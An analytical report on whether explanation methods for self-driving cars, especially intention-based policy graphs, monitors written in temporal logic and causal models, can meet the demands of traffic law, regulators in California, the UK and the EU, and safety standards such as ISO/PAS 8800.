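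This driver and one who slows to 5 mph and rolls through the stop sign therefore both fulfil the desires to approach the sign and to ignore it, but only the second driver has broken the law.

The choice of measure greatly affects the result. In the thesis, the car braked or stopped in only 45.2% of the frames in which it was moving near a stop sign. The 2025 paper, using essentially the same definition, reports that the car fulfilled the intention to approach a stop sign 83.6% of the time. The second figure is higher partly because it excludes states below the threshold and partly because it allows the car several frames to brake.

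Both works suggest that rolling stops are the likely reason for the shortfall. That may well be right, but a lawful stop also includes frames of coasting and pulling away, and the percentages can't distinguish rolling stops from lawful ones.

Another figure in the thesis is closer to what a regulator would want. Montese defined a state for a car that has just stopped near a stop sign, and the car was in that state in at most about 0.1% of frames. Each stop produces one such frame, so the drivers made at most a few dozen full stops near stop signs in the whole dataset. Dividing the number of full stops by the number of approaches to stop signs would give a compliance rate.

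The 83.6% needs checking because the paper gives the same figure for three different desires: approaching stop signs, approaching traffic lights and letting pedestrians cross at crosswalks. A table comparing day and night supports the stop-sign figure, with 0.836 by day. The three figures could match to a tenth of a percentage point by chance, but a copying error is also plausible. The figures for crosswalks and traffic lights would need recomputing before anyone could rely on them, and the code Montese has published for the thesis would be a place to start.

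### The missing stop signs at night

Montese and colleagues also built separate graphs for day and night, and for rain and dry weather. Rain made almost no difference, with the method attributing an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.3% of the time in rain and 3.2% in dry weather. Darkness seemed to make a large difference. By day, the method attributed an intention to approach a stop sign 2.6% of the time and an intention to ignore one 3.6% of the time, but at night both figures were zero.

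The paper offers three possible explanations. The vehicle's visual system may work poorly in the dark, the human annotators may have mislabelled traffic signs, or the team may have recorded the night scenes in areas without stop signs.

The first explanation doesn't work because a human was driving and the method takes its stop signs from a stored map that doesn't change with the time of day.

The two desires are defined over the same states, those in which the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, and every possible action fulfils one desire or the other. If the car had been in such a state even once at night, at least one desire would have had a value of 0.5 or more, and the method would have attributed it. So the car was never moving near a mapped stop sign in the night scenes. Either the night routes had no stop signs, or the map omitted them.

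Route choice alone could easily account for this, since Caesar and colleagues report that only 11.6% of the annotated frames come from night drives. The thesis contains a similar zero for yield signs, and in that case Montese found the cause. The maps contain only three yield signs, and the car never went near one.

The recorded drives included no encounters with stop signs at night, so a regulator could easily misread the finding of zero intentions to ignore them as perfect compliance.

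### Scene 1084

Montese and colleagues examined one event in the kind of detail a court would need. In scene 1084, the recorded car joins a main road from a side lane and starts moving into the middle-left lane. As it is finishing the manoeuvre, another car cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling. The recorded car brakes almost to a standstill, and the other car holds back. The recorded car then completes its lane change and drives on.

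At frame 14, seven seconds into the scene, the intention value for lane keeping was 0.993. The value for changing to the left lane then rose, until the value for changing to the right lane exceeded it. By frame 20, the car was on a lane divider and had almost stopped. The value for lane keeping had fallen below the threshold, and the method's output for the question "What do you intend to do?" was to change to the right lane, with a value of 0.589.

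According to the graph, the best way to fulfil that intention was to accelerate and turn right, but the car braked. When the researchers queried the reason, the method returned that braking furthered a lane change to the left, because it had a 0.2 probability of raising the left-lane intention value by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had the same probability of raising the right-lane value by 0.411.

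Montese and colleagues call the gain from braking negligible and say the car was probably avoiding an obstacle or making an emergency stop. They had not defined a desire for either, so the method could not give the explanation a witness would have given. Instead, it gave a purpose for the braking that was almost certainly wrong, and a reader could tell only from the tiny number attached to it.

The thesis included desires for avoiding obstacles, but only steering fulfilled them, so they would not have explained this braking either. For the similar cut-in in her 2026 paper, Montese suggests a better explanation, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The method could produce it if an analyst added a desire to avoid collisions. But an analyst who adds that desire after watching the video already knows why the car braked, so the graph adds little beyond a number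 for the analyst's opinion.

The numbers for a single moment may also be based on very little data. A probability of 0.2 could come from one observation out of five. An early graph in the thesis, with eleven predicates much like those in the later paper, had 2,555 states and 11,104 links between them. On average, there were about 13 frames per state and three per link, and an unusual event such as a sudden cut-in will generally have fewer.

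The scene was still useful because it exposed a gap in the nuScenes map. In the recording, the car began moving left soon after joining the main road, but the plot showed the intention to change lanes only later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road but not on the map. The lane-change desire requires the car to be on a divider, so the graph missed the start of the manoeuvre.

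Human annotators drew these maps. Fong and colleagues report that quality checks allowed an error of only one pixel, or 10 centimetres, but this evidently did not guarantee that every line was included. In a crash investigation, the same omission could make it look as though a car decided to change lanes later than it did. The researchers caught the error by comparing the plot with the recorded scene, and an investigator would have to do the same.

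### Can this show that a vehicle stays within the law?

Montese and colleagues write that their explanations have the potential to assess whether a vehicle operates within acceptable legal boundaries. *Intention-aware policy graphs for explainable autonomous driving* (Montese, Giménez Ábalos and colleagues, 2025), their companion paper for the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, claims in its abstract to demonstrate how the explanations can be used to "verify" this. The nuScenes experiment supports only the first, weaker claim.

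Traffic lights are the clearest obstacle, because a compliance check can't detect a driver running a red light without knowing the light's colour. The nuScenes map records where the lights are but not their colour, so the researchers treated every light as red. When the car didn't slow down, they could only say that the light was probably green and a violation was less likely.

The desires also leave out much of what traffic law regulates. The speed predicate is not linked to the speed limit. The lane-change desires don't distinguish between crossing a dashed line and crossing a solid one, a weakness Montese acknowledges in the thesis. The same desires are used for Boston and Singapore, although the two cities have different traffic laws and cars drive on opposite sides of the road.

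For pedestrians, the problem is partly the definitions and partly a lack of data. The 1.0% for letting people cross at a crosswalk is about 330 frames, or less than three minutes of driving. In the 16.4% of cases where the car would not brake or stop, Montese and colleagues suggest that it may have steered around pedestrians, ignored people outside its lane, or passed construction workers or police officers directing traffic. The pedestrian predicate does not distinguish between these people. The researchers think the car is unlikely to have hit anyone.

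The same ambiguity affects the results for ignoring pedestrians. The method rarely attributed this intention, but when it did, the car would fulfil it 85.5% of the time at medium or high speed and 78.9% at low speed. The paper calls this behaviour dangerous, and some of it may have been, but a driver passing a road crew at a steady 10 mph would also count as ignoring pedestrians.

Montese and colleagues did not compare their results with a list of actual violations in the 830 scenes, so it is unknown how many violations the method caught or missed, or how many lawful manoeuvres it flagged. The scenes were also hand-picked, so even a correct count would not show how often these drivers broke the law in ordinary traffic.

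The way the researchers developed their definitions is also a problem for auditing. With the first set of desires in the thesis, the method could attribute an intention only about 32% of the time, with 84% certainty. Montese took this as a sign that the predicates and desires needed redesigning. According to the 2025 paper, the researchers also chose their predicates to optimise the metrics they later reported.

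Revising definitions that score low is a sensible way to build a good description of how a car drives, but in an audit it can hide the noncompliance the regulator is looking for. A car that seldom brakes for stop signs will also score badly on the desire to approach them, and an analyst who treats low scores as drafting errors may keep rewriting the definition until the car meets it. A regulator would have to take the definitions from the traffic code and settle them before seeing the data.

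The method is more convincing as a way to find moments that deserve a closer look. An investigator with thousands of hours of recordings could use it to find drives in which a car failed to slow down near a pedestrian, then watch them and decide what happened. The paper doesn't measure how well the method would do this compared with a simple search for the same conditions, or test whether the explanations help their intended users. Montese and colleagues planned to study how the explanations affect non-experts' trust, but Montese's 2026 paper on the continuing project reports no results from such a study.

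## Can traffic law be checked without knowing what the car intended?

A stop sign requires a driver to stop, whatever the driver wanted. An investigator can compare a record of a car's speed and position with the rule without first having to propose goals for the car, which Montese and colleagues did for the nuScenes drives. Researchers write traffic rules as formulas so that software can make this comparison. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey these methods in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*.

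### From legal text to a verdict

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. It is one of the junction rules that Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) set out to encode in *Mind the Gaps*.

An engineer then has to interpret the rule. A stationary car's speed reading may not be exactly zero, so the engineer has to choose a speed that counts as stopped, such as 0.1 metres per second (m/s). They also have to choose how close to the line the car must stop. Otherwise, a car that stopped in a queue 30 metres back and then rolled through the junction would pass the check.

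Next, the engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. These languages have operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The first half of the stop rule becomes:

(the car has not crossed the line) until (the car is near the line and its speed is below 0.1 m/s)

The "until" makes the formula depend on what the car did earlier, which a policy graph does not track, so the formula can distinguish a car that creeps forward after a full stop from one that rolls through without stopping.

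Finally, a program called a monitor evaluates the formula over the driving log. Suppose the log contains four speed readings from near the line, all from before the car crossed it:

| Reading | Speed (m/s) | 0.1 minus speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.1 |

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, gives a score called robustness, which shows by how much the driving met or broke the rule. The car needed only one reading below 0.1 m/s to comply, so its score is the highest value in the last column, −0.5, which means it missed the threshold by 0.5 m/s. The score is the same whether the car's software planned to roll through, failed to detect the sign or misjudged the braking.

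The score also shows how much the result depends on the engineer's interpretation. The car would have failed with any threshold up to 0.6 m/s, so disputing the choice of 0.1 would not help its manufacturer. Tesla's rolling-stop feature worked at up to 5.6 mph, or 2.5 m/s, so a car using it could have failed by as much as 2.4 m/s. But robustness does not measure danger, so a car that rolls into a cyclist's path at 0.6 m/s gets a better score than one that crosses an empty junction at 3 m/s.

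The recording rate matters too. Between the third and fourth readings, the car could have slowed from 0.6 to 0.1 m/s and then sped up to 1.2, a total change of 1.6 m/s. If the log has two readings a second, like the nuScenes annotations, this would mean braking and accelerating at an average of 3.2 m/s², which is abrupt but possible. With ten readings a second, it would take 16 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A regulator relying on monitors therefore has to specify how often the car records its speed and how accurately it records its position relative to the line.

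### Monitors, logic programs and language models

Most of the formulas so far cover a small part of the law. According to Manas and colleagues, researchers have written German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking in temporal logic, and have since done the same for rules on right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Encoding the whole traffic code of even one jurisdiction, and keeping it up to date, remains daunting.

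Some monitors run while the car is driving. One, by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, continuously checks speed limits and the distance to other vehicles, can trigger emergency braking, and keeps a record for investigators. Albert Rizaldi and colleagues used a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to verify a monitor, so that a programming error could not cause it to miss a violation. The proof does not cover the monitor's input, so if the car's perception system misses a stop sign, a monitor that relies on that system will find no violation.

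There are few measured results, and those that Manas and colleagues give are mostly for perception. One method guesses which objects a perception system has missed, and its first guess was right 87% of the time on driving datasets that included nuScenes. Manas and colleagues report no rate of missed violations or false alarms for monitors. They describe highway experiments in which formulas helped to predict illegal lane changes by other drivers, but they don't say how much the formulas helped. The case for monitors is therefore mainly that anyone can inspect the formula and repeat the calculation. This is an advantage in a dispute, but a regulator would still want to know the error rate on real logs.

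Sartor and colleagues use logic programming instead. They write Highway Code rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a lawyer can read and a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog and run.

The system checks for a violation and for an excuse in separate steps. A monitor, standing in for a roadside camera or a police officer, records a potential violation when a vehicle has a red light and is not stopped. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission to enter the junction. If it did not, as with an ordinary car, the violation is punishable. An ambulance has permission, so its violation is mitigated and carries no penalty. The validator uses the vehicle's intention, such as entering the junction, but the monitor does not need this information.

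The researchers ran the system only in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, assumed that every sensor reading was correct, and gave no accuracy figures. Read literally, their red-light rule would also flag a car that is still braking towards the light, unless the monitor watches only the area beyond the line. The validator would not fix this, because an ordinary car has no permission to enter on red. The policy-graph desire to ignore a stop sign had much the same flaw, so leaving out intent does not prevent badly drafted definitions.

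Language models could reduce the work of encoding traffic laws. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the laws relevant to a scene and has a language model interpret them. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system finds the relevant law and the model concludes that the car should stop. It also produces a written explanation that links the rule to the action. The system could in principle work in another country if it were given that country's laws.

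Manas and colleagues warned in 2025 that a language model may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but before deploying a car, a company still needs to know which rule a regulator will apply. Manas and colleagues describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English and software translates them into temporal logic the same way every time. A language model could prepare the first draft for those experts, saving them labour without deciding individual cases.

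### Vague words, exceptions and conflicting rules

A stop rule is easier to formalise than most traffic rules, but even rule 171 requires a stopped car to wait for a "safe gap". California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions. Sensors can't measure whether a gap is safe or a speed is reasonable, so someone has to choose a numerical threshold for each.

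Case law and custom are one source of numbers. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the car in front. Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to define this precisely, drawing on court rulings and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. The gap is 50 metres at 100 km/h, and 1.8 seconds at any speed. A car following 1.9 seconds behind another would pass this test but fail a two-second rule, so a monitor's report should state which interpretation it used.

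Thresholds can also come from how people drive. Yu's team analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. McLachlan and colleagues added a 5% tolerance to speed limits to match real enforcement, which would allow 31.5 mph in a 30 mph zone. This approach is sensible for a term like "interfere", whose meaning depends on what other drivers expect, but dangerous for clear rules that people often break. If an engineer set the stopping threshold from typical human behaviour at quiet junctions, the monitor might classify rolling stops as legal.

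Manas and Paschke handle exceptions by adding conditions in a layer above the basic rule. For example, the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception allows a driver to cross it to pass a stalled vehicle if the driver takes care. The monitor can then report the crossing as a justified violation. It is easy to check from a log whether a stalled vehicle blocked the lane and whether the oncoming lane was clear. But "takes care" is another vague term, so the exception brings back the vagueness that the formula was supposed to remove.

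Rules can also conflict. In this field, a rulebook is a ranking of rules that determines which one a car should break when it cannot obey them all. Avoiding a collision, for example, would rank above staying in the centre of the lane. Censi and colleagues place ethical duties such as not harming pedestrians above traffic law, and customs such as taking turns at a merge below it. A violation is then easy to explain, because the car broke one rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one. But a court doesn't have to accept the manufacturer's ranking.

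*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a system that uses deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is permitted. The system builds arguments for conflicting actions, ranks them by the legal or ethical principles behind them, and keeps those that survive. Its explanation gives the reasons for choosing one action and rejecting the alternatives. Yu and Lu think legal explanations shouldn't rely on statistical probabilities alone, so an intention value of 0.72 would not be enough by itself to defend a manoeuvre.

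Their paper also shows how easily a formal rule can go wrong. One of its inference rules cancels the obligation to take the less preferred of two actions, but an axiom, as printed, contradicts this by making that action obligatory again. The accompanying text suggests that the axiom's terms are swapped. A similar mistake in encoded traffic law could reverse a duty, and few lawyers would notice.

### Which offences depend on intent?

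Most everyday traffic offences depend on conduct alone. Section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to stop at a stop sign, and a driver who meant to stop but didn't has still broken the rule. In Britain, failing to comply with a traffic sign is an offence under section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. Sartor and colleagues list the penalty as £100 and three points on the licence. They explain that the Highway Code uses MUST and MUST NOT for rules that come directly from legislation. Most of its other rules describe what a good driver should do.

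Some more serious offences also require no proof of purpose. In Britain, a person commits dangerous driving if their driving falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. The court compares the driving with that of an imagined driver, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove what the real driver intended.

Other offences do require a state of mind. Reckless driving in California requires wilful or wanton disregard for safety, and fleeing a police car requires an intent to evade it. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) reported that a Waymo car attempted to manoeuvre around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in November 2026. A monitor with the right map and object data could establish how the car moved relative to the patrol cars, but a prosecutor considering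 an evasion charge against a human driver would also have to prove that the driver meant to get away. Maxwell's word "tries" doesn't establish that the software had recognised the vehicles as police cars, though it is a natural way to describe what the car did.

A driverless car has no driver who could have had such an intent. Sartor and colleagues point out that a human can decide on the spot to break a rule, whereas developers have to determine a driverless car's general behaviour when they build it. The relevant state of mind is therefore more likely to be that of the people who designed or approved that behaviour.

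### What intent adds

Intent matters most when a company offers an excuse. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's new rules for driverless cars, requires a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the car's occupants or other road users. This exception concerns the system's design and does not automatically excuse an individual violation, but a company could still cite it when its car crosses a solid line.

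Suppose the car crossed the line beside a stalled lorry. The log shows that the lorry was there and the oncoming lane was clear, so a formula would classify the violation as justified. But perhaps the perception system never detected the lorry, and the car crossed because it had misread the lane markings. A regulator should care about the actual reason, because the same fault could send the car into oncoming traffic when there is no lorry.

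Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a harder case to 18 experts (12 academics and six from industry) for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast, on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing and the oncoming lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about strict compliance.

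Their answers are evidence of what specialists find acceptable, not of what the law allows. The case also shows why purpose is hard to establish. A car that passes to avoid crowding the cyclist could follow exactly the same path as one that passes to save the passenger time. A regulator might excuse only the first, but neither a monitor nor a policy graph could distinguish them. The planner's settings might reveal the difference if they show how much weight the company gave to delay.

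The second possible use of intent is to spot a problem in how cars drive before it causes a violation. If a software update lowers a fleet's intention value for braking when its cars are still 30 metres from a stop sign, an analyst might notice before many of them roll through one. Violations can also be predicted without using intentions. According to Manas and colleagues, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network on robustness scores to predict when a nearby driver was about to break a rule. A company could apply the same technique to its own cars. Intention values would probably be easier to explain to a non-expert, but the nuScenes experiment did not test whether they give an earlier or more accurate warning.

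The third use comes after a monitor has found a violation, when the regulator needs to know why it happened to judge the remedy. If the company designed the car to roll through stop signs, it has to change the design. If the network learned this from human drivers, the company has to retrain or constrain it. If the map lacked a sign, the company has to correct the map and find out what else is missing. Only the first reason is clearly an intention, and an explanation that presented the other two causes as goals would lead the regulator to the wrong remedy.

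### Who answers when nobody is driving?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives itself. When a car travels with no one in charge on board, a licensed operator also has duties. A person in charge of a self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself.

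The Act treats an event as a traffic infraction if it would have been an offence with a human in control. This test is easy to apply to a missed stop sign, but it is less clear how it applies to an offence that requires intent, because someone would have to decide what the hypothetical human intended.

The Act allows the regulator to demand information from the companies, order them to correct a problem, fine them, or suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The regulator could use these powers to request an explanation, but the Act does not require one in terms of the car's goals. The government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027, so the regulator has had little chance to show what it will ask for.

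An earlier draft of California's bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have had the manufacturer cited for a violation, much as a driver is. The legislature instead created the notice of noncompliance, which officers have been able to issue since July 2026. The enacted section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), sets no fine. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute that the violation took place. According to the California DMV, the company can lose its permit simply for failing to pass a notice on in time.

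The officer's notice states the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the licence plate, and that the automated system was engaged, but it does not cover why the car acted as it did. Under its new rules, the California DMV may then require further data, such as the car's speed and the system's braking and steering commands. With those data and an accurate position for the stop line, a monitor could check the officer's allegation.

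The rules require cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must preserve it for three years, but there is no matching duty for a violation without a collision. The audio and video that the rules list for notices begin with the traffic stop, after the violation is over. The list is only a set of examples, so the department can ask for more, but the company may no longer have it.

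The department can ask for an explanation at the next stage by sending a Preliminary Information Notice or a more formal Request for Information. In either case, the manufacturer may have to describe the factors that "led to or caused" the incident, identify every similar incident, give the software version and say what it has done to prevent a repetition. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* presents the Request for Information as a way for the department to keep overseeing a company after granting it a permit.

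This is a demand for causes, close to the first of the three questions in Doshi-Velez and colleagues' standard for a legally useful explanation. The rules do not mention the car's goals or prescribe a method for finding causes, so a company could answer with an engineer's reading of the log, a monitor's output or a policy graph. It would have a strong incentive to be careful, because its permit can be suspended or revoked if the information is incorrect or misleading.

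The department can also act on conduct, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

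The rules allow the department to impose such a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, without establishing why the cars behaved as they did. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then.

Causes matter more for getting the restriction lifted. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The November incidents could mean that the earlier remedy was incomplete, or they could have a different cause and only look similar from outside. To lift a restriction, the department requires data on how the company has addressed the deficiencies, and Waymo can hardly provide that without knowing which explanation is correct.

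## Which kinds of explanation meet the demands of safety standards?

Safety standards require developers to look for the causes of incidents much earlier than the California DMV, which asks about them after something has gone wrong. They also demand more than traffic rules, which apply to a car's conduct at a particular junction and which a badly designed car can comply with by luck. Under a safety standard, the developer has to produce evidence about what could go wrong, why, and how the company will control the risk for as long as the cars are on the road.

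### What the standards require

ISO 21448 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, covers dangers that arise in cars even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a cyclist against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 account of how harm develops. A triggering condition, such as the low sun, activates a fault or weakness in an AI component. The component then makes an error, which can spread through the system until the car does something dangerous.

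The developer brings its evidence together in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. One claim in the argument might be that the car makes a full stop at every stop sign in its service area, with map checks, simulations and road tests as evidence. If the fleet later starts rolling through stop signs, the developer has to revisit the claim as well as the software.

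IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineers' association, sets separate levels of transparency for each audience. According to Buiten and colleagues, the audiences include incident investigators and people who advise on litigation. Litigants should get records of how the company developed the system, such as risk assessments and audit trails. These records could show a cyclist's lawyer whether the company had ever considered the danger of rolling stops, though they don't explain any single decision. Buiten and colleagues also cite research in which engineers wanted to know what a system believed and what it was trying to do, so there is some professional demand for intent-based explanations.

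### Turning clauses into a test

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, examined which explanation methods can supply the evidence that safety standards demand. They derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 (an older standard on malfunctions) and AMLAS (a University of York guide to arguing that machine learning is safe). The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation.

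For example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer's safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in the chain that leads to harm. The researchers turned this into the criterion that a method's output must contain "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". They then scored each method on whether its type of output could ever meet the criterion, however well someone applied the method. A method gets two points if its output can meet the criterion, one if it can in part, and none if it can't.

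SHAP, the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining automated driving, scores zero out of two on this criterion. It ranks a model's inputs by how much each contributed to the output. A ranking might put sun glare first and speed second, but it doesn't show how the glare led to the missed cyclist and then to the collision. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a formula for each effect, scores two by definition. A counterfactual scores one because it covers only one causal path at a time.

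| Method | What it produces | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path of influence | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | A changed fact and the decision that would follow | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | A short text giving an action, its target and a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
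| Grad-CAM | A heat map of influential parts of an image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, the researchers subtracted the best non-causal method's score from the best causal method's score and divided the result by the maximum:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

At the hazard identification stage, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of 5/8, or about 62%. The gap was 50% at incident investigation (8 against 4) and data management (6 against 3). Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. These percentages compare methods with one another and do not measure the share of incidents that a causal model can explain.

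The gap is so large for incident investigation because the criteria require a method to locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, establish whether the trigger was already known, and help the company update its safety case. If perception loses track of a stop sign and the planner therefore fails to brake, the failure to brake is only a symptom. To establish this, an investigator has to know what the planner would have done if perception had kept track of the sign. A method that only finds correlations can't provide that information.

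The result depends largely on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "causal" in the strict sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which intervening on a cause changes the outcome. A criterion based on this reading requires arrows from causes to effects, so it favors methods that draw them. Engineers also use the word for any well-reasoned account, and the researchers accept that other readings would produce criteria less tied to one type of method.

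The researchers also did the scoring themselves. Their conclusions hold if any single score changes by one point, but a different reading of the clauses could change several scores at once. The data-management result depends most on interpretation, since two of its three criteria are interpretations of the clauses. The incident-investigation result depends less on it, because three of the four criteria closely follow the wording of the standards, and confusing a symptom with a root cause would lead to the wrong repair under any reading.

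### The test on driving clips

To test the methods, the researchers used 1,996 recorded driving clips and about 78,000 versions degraded by extra brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. The driving system, a single NVIDIA model, produces a path for the car and a written reason for the action, called a chain-of-causation trace. The researchers measured how far the path deviated under each disturbance and checked whether the written reasons changed. They then tried to explain the path deviations with SHAP and a structural causal model. They didn't test the other three methods.

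Each method produced the type of output the researchers had predicted. They call this a sanity check rather than a validation, and the result was almost guaranteed because SHAP always produces a ranking.

The causal model's explanations linked only brightness, darkness and noise to deviations in the path. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but not rain, motion blur or the blocked sensor. However, a simple comparison of clean and degraded clips detected an effect on the driving for all seven disturbances, including those three. Although the causal model received full marks for hazard identification, a developer who relied on it would have left three real hazards out of the safety case.

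The study also tested whether the original disturbance could be identified from the system's later signals, which is close to what an incident investigator has to do. The diagnosis was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%).

SHAP was more useful than you would expect from its score. Priyadershi and colleagues looked at silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the real disturbance among its top five factors in 52.9% of the cases they matched. They therefore think a method that fails their criteria can still help screen for likely causes, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence.

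In one silent failure, the car approached a stop signal at low speed under extra brightness, and its path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth in importance. The causal model had access to the brightness setting because the researchers had recorded it in the data, but investigators have no such label after a real crash. The part the model learned for itself identified a later symptom instead of the brightness.

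The written reasons are the study's closest equivalent to an intent-based explanation. Some part of the written text changed in 48.4% of the quarter of degraded clips with the largest deviations. In the rest, the car's stated action, target and reason stayed the same even though its path went badly wrong.

### Where intent-based explanations fit

Priyadershi and colleagues did not score explanations based on inferred goals, so the scores below extend their study by applying its rule to a policy graph. The scores cover the 11 criteria that the study sets out for three of the stages.

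| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard identification** | **2 of 8** | |
| Chain from condition to hazard | 1 | The links show what followed what, not what caused it |
| Size of each effect | 0 | An intention value forecasts behaviour but doesn't measure the effect of changing a condition |
| Control for other influences | 0 | Counts alone can't separate the effect of rain from that of heavier traffic in the rain |
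| List of triggering conditions | 1 | The graph can show where braking is rare, if the analyst included the relevant condition |
| **Runtime monitoring** | **4 of 6** | |
| Fast enough to use while driving | 2 | Software can look up values calculated in advance |
| Detects anomalies | 1 | Unusual states stand out, but many of them are harmless |
| Updates a safety indicator | 1 | The value changes as the car moves, but it reflects safety only if the analyst chose suitable desires |
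| **Incident investigation** | **2 of 8** | |
| Locates the fault | 0 | The graph contains no components |
| Separates root cause from symptom | 0 | It contains only behaviour, which is where symptoms appear |
| Classifies the trigger as known or unknown | 1 | It shows whether the state had occurred before, but not whether it triggered the failure |
| Helps to update the safety case | 1 | It can show that the fleet no longer drives as the company claimed |

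Four points out of six would equal the best score in the study for runtime monitoring. Another assessor might change several of these scores by a point, but a policy graph probably could not score any points for locating a fault, because cars with different faults can produce identical graphs.

A policy graph could also help a developer check its driving data. One such graph revealed that the nuScenes night drives contain no stop signs, the kind of gap that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for in a dataset. Anyone could also have found this gap without the graph by checking the routes against the map.

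Safety engineers do need to know the designer's intent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or unintended behaviour, with respect to the system's design intent. By that definition, Tesla's deliberate rolling stops were not a malfunction. A developer should write down its design intent before the car is on the road.

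### What approval rules require in 2026

The same regulation governs type approval, the official permission to put a model of vehicle on the European market. The manufacturer must explain how the system works in general, including how each input variable affects the car's behaviour. Its safety analysis must cover how the system makes decisions and complies with national traffic rules. The approval authority makes spot checks to see whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the company has built what it describes. Describing the effect of each variable is laborious for a modular car and would be close to meaningless for an end-to-end network that takes in raw camera images. For such a network, the company would need some kind of summary, perhaps from a method like SHAP.

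The regulation expresses acceptable risk as a rate. Its indicative figure is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, although manufacturers may justify other measures. A fleet could meet that target even if no one could explain any of its crashes.

One provision almost requires an explanation of a single decision. The car must record 17 kinds of occurrence, including a collision, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and an abandoned lane change. It must store the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" with each one, though a short fault code might satisfy this. Rolling through a stop sign isn't one of the 17, so in the stop-sign crash the first relevant entry might be the collision, and the recorded reason might be only that the car had hit something.

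The manufacturer must also report serious collisions without delay to the authorities, who can ask for the data behind its reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards unlimited production of cars with that feature. It didn't change the list of recorded occurrences.

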